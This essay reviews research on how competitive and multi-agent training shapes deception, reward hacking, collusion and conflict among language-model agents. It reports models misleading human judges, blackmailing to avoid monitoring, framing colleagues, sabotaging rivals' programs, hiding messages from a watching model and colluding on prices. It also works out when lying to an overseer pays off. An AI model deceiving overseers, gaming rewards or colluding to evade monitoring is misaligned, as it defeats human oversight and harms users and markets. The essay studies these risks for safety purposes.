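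An agent has the skill to deceive an overseer if it could make the overseer believe something false, the disposition if it would do so without being told to, and an incentive if the situation rewards it for doing so. It can have one of these without the others. *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that ChatGPT, when asked how a character could mislead someone, sometimes replied that it would not assist in illegal activities. It answered when told to begin with "I would", so the refusals were evidence about its disposition rather than its skill.

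### Learning to fool people by fooling machines

The closest test of whether skill at deceiving AIs transfers to humans comes from research meant to make AI reasoning easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large language model, the prover, to solve grade-school maths problems. A much smaller model, the verifier, judged whether the solutions were correct. The prover had to convince the verifier with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with wrong ones in its "sneaky" role.

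Let *V* be the verifier's score for a solution, minus the average score for solutions to the same problem in the same role. The sneaky prover's reward was:

- *V* for a wrong solution that scored above average
- −*V* for a correct solution that scored above average
- −1 for any other solution

Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. People working under time pressure also became worse at spotting these mistakes, even though the prover had trained only against the verifier. This is what one would expect if the skill transfers to deceiving humans, but Kirchner and colleagues describe this part of their work as a pilot study with design flaws.

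The same network learned both a helpful role and a deceptive one. In the helpful role, its solutions became more accurate and easier for people to check, so learning to deceive in one role did not make it deceptive in the other. However, its training rewarded honest work as well as deception, and a contest might not reward honest work.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested people more carefully in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a model to get high scores from a second model that predicts human ratings. They used it to train one model to answer questions about long passages. They trained another to write programs, rewarding it when a program passed its two simplest tests. They then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer and ten students ten minutes to judge each program.

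| Task | Wrong outputs people accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with ratings specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with general ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models were barely more accurate than before, but their mistakes were more convincing. They made up more persuasive evidence and wrote programs that were hard to read but passed the simple tests people tried. Models trained on whether their answers were actually correct misled people far less often.

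These models had no rivals, and nobody told them to mislead anyone. They learned to satisfy an automatic judge, and what they learned also convinced people. This is good evidence that the skill can transfer, but weaker evidence that the models are disposed to deceive, because a model can give a convincing wrong answer without internally representing it as wrong.

Deceiving a judge is harder for a model that has not trained against it. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the correct answers to difficult science questions and told to defend wrong ones. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, could question it for up to 12 rounds. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 cases, and in 18 of 198 when Sonnet was also told that it was facing a smaller model and should keep up a convincing defence. Sonnet had not trained against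 Haiku, whereas Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover had trained against its own judge.

The skill could also spread more simply, through written text. In *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), language models kept notes on what they had learned from their games, and DeepSeek-V3.1 built up a set of strategies for deceiving other players. The researchers warn that the same method could produce deceptive prompts for use outside the game. Another model could then use those prompts without having played.

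### Competing for an audience

An overseer choosing between competing AI systems is much like a customer choosing between sellers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied the effects of training models to win such choices. Two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A simulated audience of 20 people, played by another language model, chose between pairs of messages. The models then trained on the winning messages and, in one version, also on the audience's comments.

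This table shows how often a checking model, GPT-4o, found problems in messages from the version that used comments:

| Problem | Qwen before → after | Llama before → after |
|---|---|---|
| False or misleading sales claims | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

Most of the rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One pitch said a watch case was made of silicone when the product description did not mention the material. But the increase in misleading sales pitches was tiny, about four more per model across 1,024 products. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography, misleading sales claims still increased, but election disinformation did not rise on average, and social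 media disinformation rose in only one of four comparisons.

People also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). Persuasion learned from simulated customers therefore worked on people too, though something other than the false claims may have persuaded them.

These results show that competing for approval can reward dishonesty towards the judge. El and Zou tested each model on the same kind of task it had trained on, so the results don't show that the dishonesty spreads to other kinds of task. The competition was also limited, since each message competed with another from the same model.

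### Does misconduct spread?

Training a model on one narrow kind of misconduct can make it behave badly in many other situations. The most closely studied case is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that models that learned to reward hack also sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users. A training prompt that presented reward hacking as acceptable greatly reduced this other misbehavior.

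Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with an openly available model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by writing in the answers the tests expected. The researchers then put it in unrelated situations. In one, it could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that would monitor it. In another, it could gain more influence by framing a colleague for breaking the law.

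Models that learned to hack behaved worse in these situations than models trained on a version without loopholes. But when the training prompt said that hacking was acceptable, models learned to hack and still behaved about as well as those that never did.

Bluffing in poker and lying in Among Us are within the rules. If permission keeps misconduct from spreading to other settings, deception learned in these games may be less likely to spread than cheating the developers forbade. El and Zou's sellers were instructed to be truthful, so their deception is closer to the forbidden kind. Nobody seems to have directly tested whether permission makes this difference.

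The spread from reward hacking to wider misconduct is also less reliable than the first reports suggested. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce the Anthropic result at the UK AI Security Institute. Their models consistently learned to hack, but according to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, wider misconduct appeared only in some models and runs. A prompt asking the model to hack produced the most misconduct on average, the opposite of what the Anthropic work would predict, but Golechha and colleagues agree that their data are too noisy to conclude much from this.

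Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model in advance that reward hacking was acceptable, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described hacking as a useful way to find flaws. Afterwards the model described hacking favourably, even when challenged. But once it learned to hack, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to hack without this training. An agent's statement that it would lie only in games is therefore weak evidence about how training in those games will change it.

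### Honest until it looks like a game

An agent might also behave honestly in most settings but lie when something reminds it of the game. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, came close to testing this, though without competition. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions falsely. They prompted it to answer trivia incorrectly and respond to everything else truthfully and helpfully, much as a developer might tell an agent to lie only during a game.

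The researchers then asked unrelated questions, such as how to make money quickly, and counted harmful or otherwise misaligned answers. When they included the training prompt, 11.6% of answers were misaligned, even though the prompt required truthful answers to these questions. They found no misaligned answers when they instead used prompts that required obvious or correct trivia answers.

In this test, GPT-4.1 had learned from its own lies, as an agent does in reinforcement learning. When it learned from another model's lies, the misaligned share rose to 21.6%. Learning through play might therefore cause less misalignment than imitating another model's lies, but Dubiński and colleagues didn't find this benefit in every model.

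Later honesty training may help without removing the problem. Dubiński and colleagues first trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code, which made it misbehave in other ways. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. It gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but about 0.4% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt resembled a coding task. For an agent trained on social deduction games, the equivalent cue might be a vote, a secret or a rival bidder. An overseer who tested the agent only in ordinary conversation could miss misbehaviour triggered by such cues.

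Honesty can also carry over from other settings into games. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) had four language models choose between four rooms. Three contained food, which was worth more to a player who didn't have to share it, and the fourth was deadly. Only one player knew which room was deadly. Nobody told it to deceive the others, but its instructions said its knowledge was secret and that it should maximise its score.

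Across eight leading models, the informed player deceived the others in 73% of runs, either by making false statements or by staying silent while others were in danger. In a separate test, Qwen3.6-27B deceived the others in 86% of runs. After honesty training based on scenarios unrelated to the game, its rate fell to 6%.

This suggests that a disposition towards honesty can carry over from one setting to another, so a disposition towards dishonesty might too. But honesty seemed to put the informed Qwen player at a disadvantage. It got a food room to itself in 80% of runs before the training and 37% afterwards, though part of the fall may have come from the other players' faster responses. If developers then trained the model to win this game, the reward would push it back towards deception. The effects of honesty training are therefore more likely to last if it comes after competitive training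 or continues alongside it.

### How overseers differ from rivals

A crewmate in Among Us knows only what it has seen and heard. An overseer can read an agent's complete records, replay a situation, examine the agent's network and retrain it. These powers should make lying less attractive. Suppose that a successful lie gains the agent *g*, a lie that is caught costs it *L*, and the probability of being caught is *d*. Lying then pays on average if

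(1 − *d*)*g* > *dL*

which is the same as *d* < *g*/(*g* + *L*). If success gains as much as failure costs, lying pays as long as the agent is caught less than half the time. If being caught costs nine times as much, lying pays only if the probability of being caught is below 10%.

However, a trained agent may not make this calculation. An agent trained only against rivals may never have been penalised by an overseer. A language model may have learned from its training text that developers can retrain it, but this knowledge won't necessarily guide its behaviour.

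Casey and colleagues' experiment suggests that most models deceive less when other players know to question them. When the researchers told all the players that one of them knew which room was deadly, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. It went from 90% to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5. But it stayed high in Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6, and a few informed players lied outright instead of staying silent. False statements were the main form of deception in 42 of 392 runs, compared with one when players weren't told. Nearly all of these were denials of having the secret information. The questioners were other AIs, so the models might respond differently to people.

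Overseers also have weaknesses that rivals may not. In McNally and Jackson's model, deceivers gain from others' willingness to cooperate. Players in Werewolf expect to hear lies, whereas someone reading a report from an AI assistant may assume it is honest. Human overseers also have limited time, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators did.

Looking inside the network doesn't yet reliably reveal deception either. Wen and colleagues tested a probe that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a particular cue. On their own models, which had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it, the probe did little better than guessing. Tests on planted deception can therefore make a detector look more reliable than it is.

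Oversight can itself select for deception. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) describes simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" during a test meant to remove those that reproduced too fast. An overseer who repeatedly removes the agents that get caught can similarly favour agents that hide better, unless the checks catch those too. Agents and overseers would then be in a Machiavellian competition, even if the agents had never competed with each other.

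### An experiment that could answer the question

Researchers could make several copies of one language model and give them different training:

| Group | Training |
|---|---|
| Deceivers | Win a hidden-role game by misleading other models that are also learning |
| Permitted deceivers | The same, with a prompt saying that lying is part of this game and honesty matters elsewhere |
| Honest players | The same amount of play, but only in roles where telling the truth helps them win |
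| Unchanged | None |

The most important comparison is with the honest players, because practising the game might change a model even if it never lies. The rewards would also have to penalise these players for inventing evidence, as Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates did.

To measure skill, the researchers would ask every copy to convince people of wrong answers to a set of questions. Each copy would also receive the right answers, as the deceptive model does in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), so that differences between the groups would depend less on their knowledge of the subject.

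To measure disposition, they would have the copies do ordinary work for people with no instruction to deceive and nothing to gain from it. For example, a copy might have to review 20 files, of which only 12 would open, and then report what it had done. The effect of learning to deceive would be

*T* = P(false report | deceiver) − P(false report | honest player)

If deceivers claimed to have reviewed all the files in 12% of cases and honest players in 5%, *T* would be seven percentage points.

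Researchers would measure the effect of incentives by repeating the task with a higher score for a complete review and varying the chance that the overseer checks the records. They would also add reminders of the game, such as a vote or a rival assistant. Half the copies in each group would then receive honesty training and take all the tests again.

Each group would need at least five separate training runs, because identical training can produce quite different models. If deceivers were better than honest players at misleading people when told to, but no more likely to file false reports, competition would have made them more skilled at deception but not more inclined to it. If they lied only when the task resembled the game, ordinary honesty tests would miss the lying and leave overseers too confident in the agents.

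## What should we expect of populations of AI agents trained against each other?

Training AI agents against each other will probably make them better at the contest, but less reliably better at anything else. Early on, it will often teach them to exploit flaws in the scoring. Whether they become deceptive or cooperative depends largely on developers' choices, such as how rewards depend on agents' relative performance and whether the same agents meet again. Cooperation isn't always good for people, because agents that learn to rely on each other can collude.

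These are predictions rather than findings. Developers have disclosed little about how they train agents in groups, and most of what they have disclosed involves teamwork.

### Who trains agents in groups?

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys work up to May 2026 on training teams of language models. Zhang could assign a type of reward to 51 of the 84 works. Of those, ten rewarded the whole team for a shared result, 15 mixed several kinds of reward, and only four based the reward on a debate. Zhang picked the works by hand, so these counts don't represent the whole field.

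The clearest industrial example of trained teamwork is a system from the Chinese company Moonshot, described in *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026). A main model, the orchestrator, splits a task into parts and hands them to sub-agents that work at the same time. Only the orchestrator is trained, partly because a correct final answer doesn't reveal which sub-agents did good work. The sub-agents are frozen and can't adapt to each other, which rules out a Machiavellian dynamic among them.

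OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run several agents in parallel, but Zhang found no public statement on whether either company trains its agents to coordinate.

Competitive training is more common in research on games. Liu and colleagues' SPIRAL and the larger collection of games by Li and colleagues use one policy for both players. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses one policy, with a different prompt for each player.

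The main exception at a leading developer is the attacker model in OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026). It specialises in prompt injection, planting instructions in an email, web page or file so that an AI agent obeys them instead of its user. OpenAI trained it alongside a varied group of defender models. OpenAI rewarded the attacker for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their original tasks. The training used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest runs of this kind.

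Many other agents meet only after training. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that solved that problem had around 10,000 agents working at once and exchanged 2.7 million messages. Such a group's behavior reflects what its members had already learned, so it is evidence about competition only if they competed during training.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a slower kind of selection can still act on agents that never trained together. Developers and customers keep the models that perform well and drop the rest. If a model does well by outmanoeuvring others, its successors may inherit that tendency.

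### An arms race over hidden instructions

The skills GPT-Red learned transferred to situations outside its training. When OpenAI tested it on new scenarios against an older model, GPT-5.1, it found a successful attack in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human attackers. It also practised on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order. However, every target was an AI agent open to the same kind of attack.

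The defenders improved too. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on the later GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.

That last figure is weak evidence about future attackers, because GPT-Red had finished learning by then. Tseng and colleagues' Go programs also learned to stop the attacks they had faced, then lost to newly trained attackers. A better measure of lasting progress would be how much training a new attacker needs to beat GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with what it needed to beat earlier models. OpenAI keeps developing new attackers and tested GPT-6 Astra against the latest ones.

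### Loopholes come early

Hammond and colleagues sort failures in groups of agents into three types. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when people don't want them to. The experiments suggest that a more mundane problem is likely to appear first, in which agents find a way to score well without doing the task.

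An agent can learn to exploit a loophole directly from the reward because the exploit works regardless of what the other agents do, whereas a social strategy earns reward only once the others behave predictably enough to be worth anticipating.

The Kimi Team had to design around this. Their orchestrator tended to do everything itself, so they added a reward for starting sub-agents. That created an opening for "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator starts lots of sub-agents without dividing the work sensibly. The full reward was

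*r* = λ₁ × (reward for starting sub-agents) + λ₂ × (share of sub-agents that finish) + (quality of the final result)

The second term discourages useless sub-agents, and the team reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training so that only the result counted in the end. They also measured time by the slowest sub-agent in each group. If an orchestrator splits 40 steps evenly between four sub-agents, the stage takes 10 steps plus one for the orchestrator, or 11 in total. The orchestrator gains nothing by adding six idle sub-agents, because the total stays at 11.

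Zhang lists similar problems in other teams. Some agents let their teammates do the work when everyone shares the reward. Others write longer messages when a judge scores them, or make pointless tool calls when tool calls earn credit.

If this prediction is right, reward should rise early in training while an independent measure of the task stays flat. Hide-and-seek is a partial counterexample, since agents learned to chase and build shelters long before they learned to surf on boxes. The prediction applies mainly to flaws that are easy to find by chance. Researchers could test it by planting such flaws in several environments. If agents regularly developed social strategies before finding the flaws, the prediction would be wrong.

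### Copies of one model add little variety

Zero-sum training with one policy, or only a few, should produce narrow skill that levels off or cycles, because the agents mostly share the same blind spots. Agents would then win at a steady rate against current rivals but get erratic results against unfamiliar opponents and saved opponents from earlier in training. A single policy that kept improving against unfamiliar opponents over a long training run would be evidence against this prediction.

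Recent experiments show that copies of the same model can behave very similarly. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents running the same model set out to build a game, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another test, agents flooded a shared system that could handle only a limited number of jobs with automatic requests, and in one run it accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents have different instructions and histories.

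Hammond and colleagues give a more alarming warning that agents could keep exploiting each other's weaknesses and gain ever greater abilities in ways nobody can predict. That could happen in a setting as rich as the internet. But the contests studied so far mostly stall, as hide-and-seek did after six strategies. Developers who want escalation have had to design for it, as OpenAI did by supplying a varied group of defenders and many kinds of scenario.

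### Learning whom to trust

When agents have varied partners and meet them repeatedly, they benefit from learning about each one, so we should expect them to form opponent models. The best evidence so far comes from Weis and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma agents, which learned to identify unfamiliar partners from their moves.

Anthropic measured how well its models do this, and it doesn't report training them for it. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so its lies eventually contradicted honest scouts' reports, but nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. At higher lying rates, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%, while its newer Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

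Training among partners who sometimes lie would probably raise these scores, but agents might either learn which partners lie or just become suspicious of everyone. If they had opponent models, shuffling the scouts' names between decisions would remove most of the improvement. The prediction would fail if shuffling made no difference.

General suspicion among agents would also do harm. Anthropic also gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts all four knew pointed to the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew pointed to the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17–36%, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. To choose well as a group, agents have to share what only they know, and the others have to believe them.

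### The case for cooperation

The more hopeful expectation is that agents who meet repeatedly will learn to be cooperative and honest, because cheating costs them future cooperation. The argument works on paper. Take the payoffs from McNally, Brown and Jackson's prisoner's dilemma: 6 points each for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 7 for defecting against a cooperator. Suppose that:

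- after each round, the players meet again with probability *w*
- a player notices a defection with probability *d* (its own results may be too noisy to reveal every one)
- once it notices, it defects forever

A cheat gains one point per round until its partner notices, and loses four points per round from then on. Cheating doesn't pay if

*d* ≥ (1 − *w*) / (4*w*)

Fairly poor detection can keep agents honest if they are likely to meet again. If the players have a 50% chance of meeting again, each needs to notice a quarter of defections to deter cheating. At 90%, noticing 3% is enough. Below 20%, even perfect detection can't prevent cheating.

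However, this shows only that cooperation can last, not that agents will arrive at it. Two players who always defect also have no reason to change. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. They did this even though some decision theorists argue that near-identical agents should cooperate, since each can expect the other to make the same choice.

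Results also differ between models playing by the same rules. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which language models played a repeated social dilemma over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Claude populations cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 populations started at about 70% and declined, and Gemini populations were often below 60%. Since the rules were identical, the difference must have come from what the models had learned beforehand.

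The best recent evidence for the hopeful view is that agents have become better at resolving conflicts with each other. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The agents assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and shut down each other's programs and accounts. Some disguised their own code as another agent's. In most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or never ended, but 98% of the 120 runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

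*Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of agents, argues that miscoordination is a technical fault that better standards can fix, but that conflict and collusion follow from the agents' incentives, so under some conditions no amount of safety training will prevent them. Incentives clearly matter, but the models in Anthropic's experiment behaved very differently under the same conflicting instructions. Safety training may not remove a conflict, but it seems able to change how agents handle one. It is less certain that a truce would survive training that rewarded agents for winning such conflicts.

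### When cooperation is collusion

The reasoning that makes partners honest also holds a cartel together. Suppose that *n* sellers with the same costs share the profit from a high price. One of them could undercut the rest and take nearly all the profit for one round, but a price war would then leave everyone with nothing. Keeping the price high is the better choice if

*w* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

With three sellers, the chance of another round has to be at least 67%. With eight, it has to be 88%.

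Anthropic tested groups of three to eight agents in a pricing game of this kind, in which each agent had the same wholesale cost and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still colluded by matching the prices on a public board to the penny.

Much simpler programs may have learned to collude in real markets. Many German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. Profit margins rose by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across all markets with more than one station. Hammond and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to collude.

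Reading the agents' messages may not be enough to stop this. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues report, one language model tried to send another a hidden message inside ordinary text while a third watched. GPT-4 succeeded undetected 26% of the time, GPT-3.5 18% and GPT-2 never. These models are all old now, so current ones may do better.

Agents trained together for a long time should become more honest with each other without necessarily becoming more honest with people. They might keep their promises to partners, for example, while prices rise or their reports to an overseer become less accurate. It would count against this prediction if agents that learned to cooperate with each other were equally fair to outsiders who couldn't retaliate.

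### Where deceivers do well

Deception should persist where agents cooperate only with those who seem cooperative and where detection is imperfect, as in McNally and Jackson's model. How common it becomes should depend on how quickly detection improves. Deceivers have little time to benefit from a new trick if detectors learn from it within a few rounds, but the trick can keep working for months if detectors learn only when a developer releases a new model.

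Researchers could test this by training several populations that differ only in how often the detectors update. More frequent updates should leave fewer deceivers, and freezing the detectors should bring deceivers back. The prediction would fail if deception were equally common in every population, or if it disappeared even when most of it went unnoticed.

It covers only deception that exploits trust. The agents that disguised their code in Anthropic's experiment were hiding from enemies in an open conflict.

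### Choices that tip the balance

The most basic choice is whether to reward agents for their own results or for beating others. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose each player's reward is its score minus its rival's:

| Moves | Ordinary reward for each player | Reward for doing better than the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 and 6 | 0 and 0 |
| Both defect | 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 |
| One defects, one cooperates | 7 and 1 | +6 and −6 |

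When agents are rewarded only for how they score relative to each other, mutual cooperation is worth no more than mutual defection, so a mixed-motive game becomes zero-sum. Hammond and colleagues suspect that ranking agents against each other favours traits such as deceptiveness and spite, but they list the effect of relative rewards as an open question, which would be fairly easy to test.

Training against varied partners makes agents harder to exploit, but it can also produce a better exploiter, as it did with GPT-Red. OpenAI keeps that model separate from the ones it releases. If a single network had played both attacker and defender, as in most self-play, the released model would have learned the attacks too.

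Detection works best if the detector doesn't share the agents' weaknesses. Zhang warns that a judge from the same family of models as the agents it scores can drift together with them until its scores mean little. A judge that relies on something outside the models, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs, avoids this problem but isn't always available.

The hardest choice is whether to give agents persistent identities. Without them, an agent that cheats can return under a new name and escape punishment. A second paper called *Institutional AI* (2026), on simulated markets, lists changeable identities and the difficulty of tracing responsibility to a particular agent among the open problems in preventing collusion. But persistent identities also help sellers maintain a price agreement. Developers could give agents permanent identities that overseers can trace, and regularly move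 the agents between markets so that no group stays together for long. The moves would have to be frequent, since Anthropic's agents needed only three rounds to agree on prices. Even that may fail with copies of one model, which might choose the same high price without ever having interacted.
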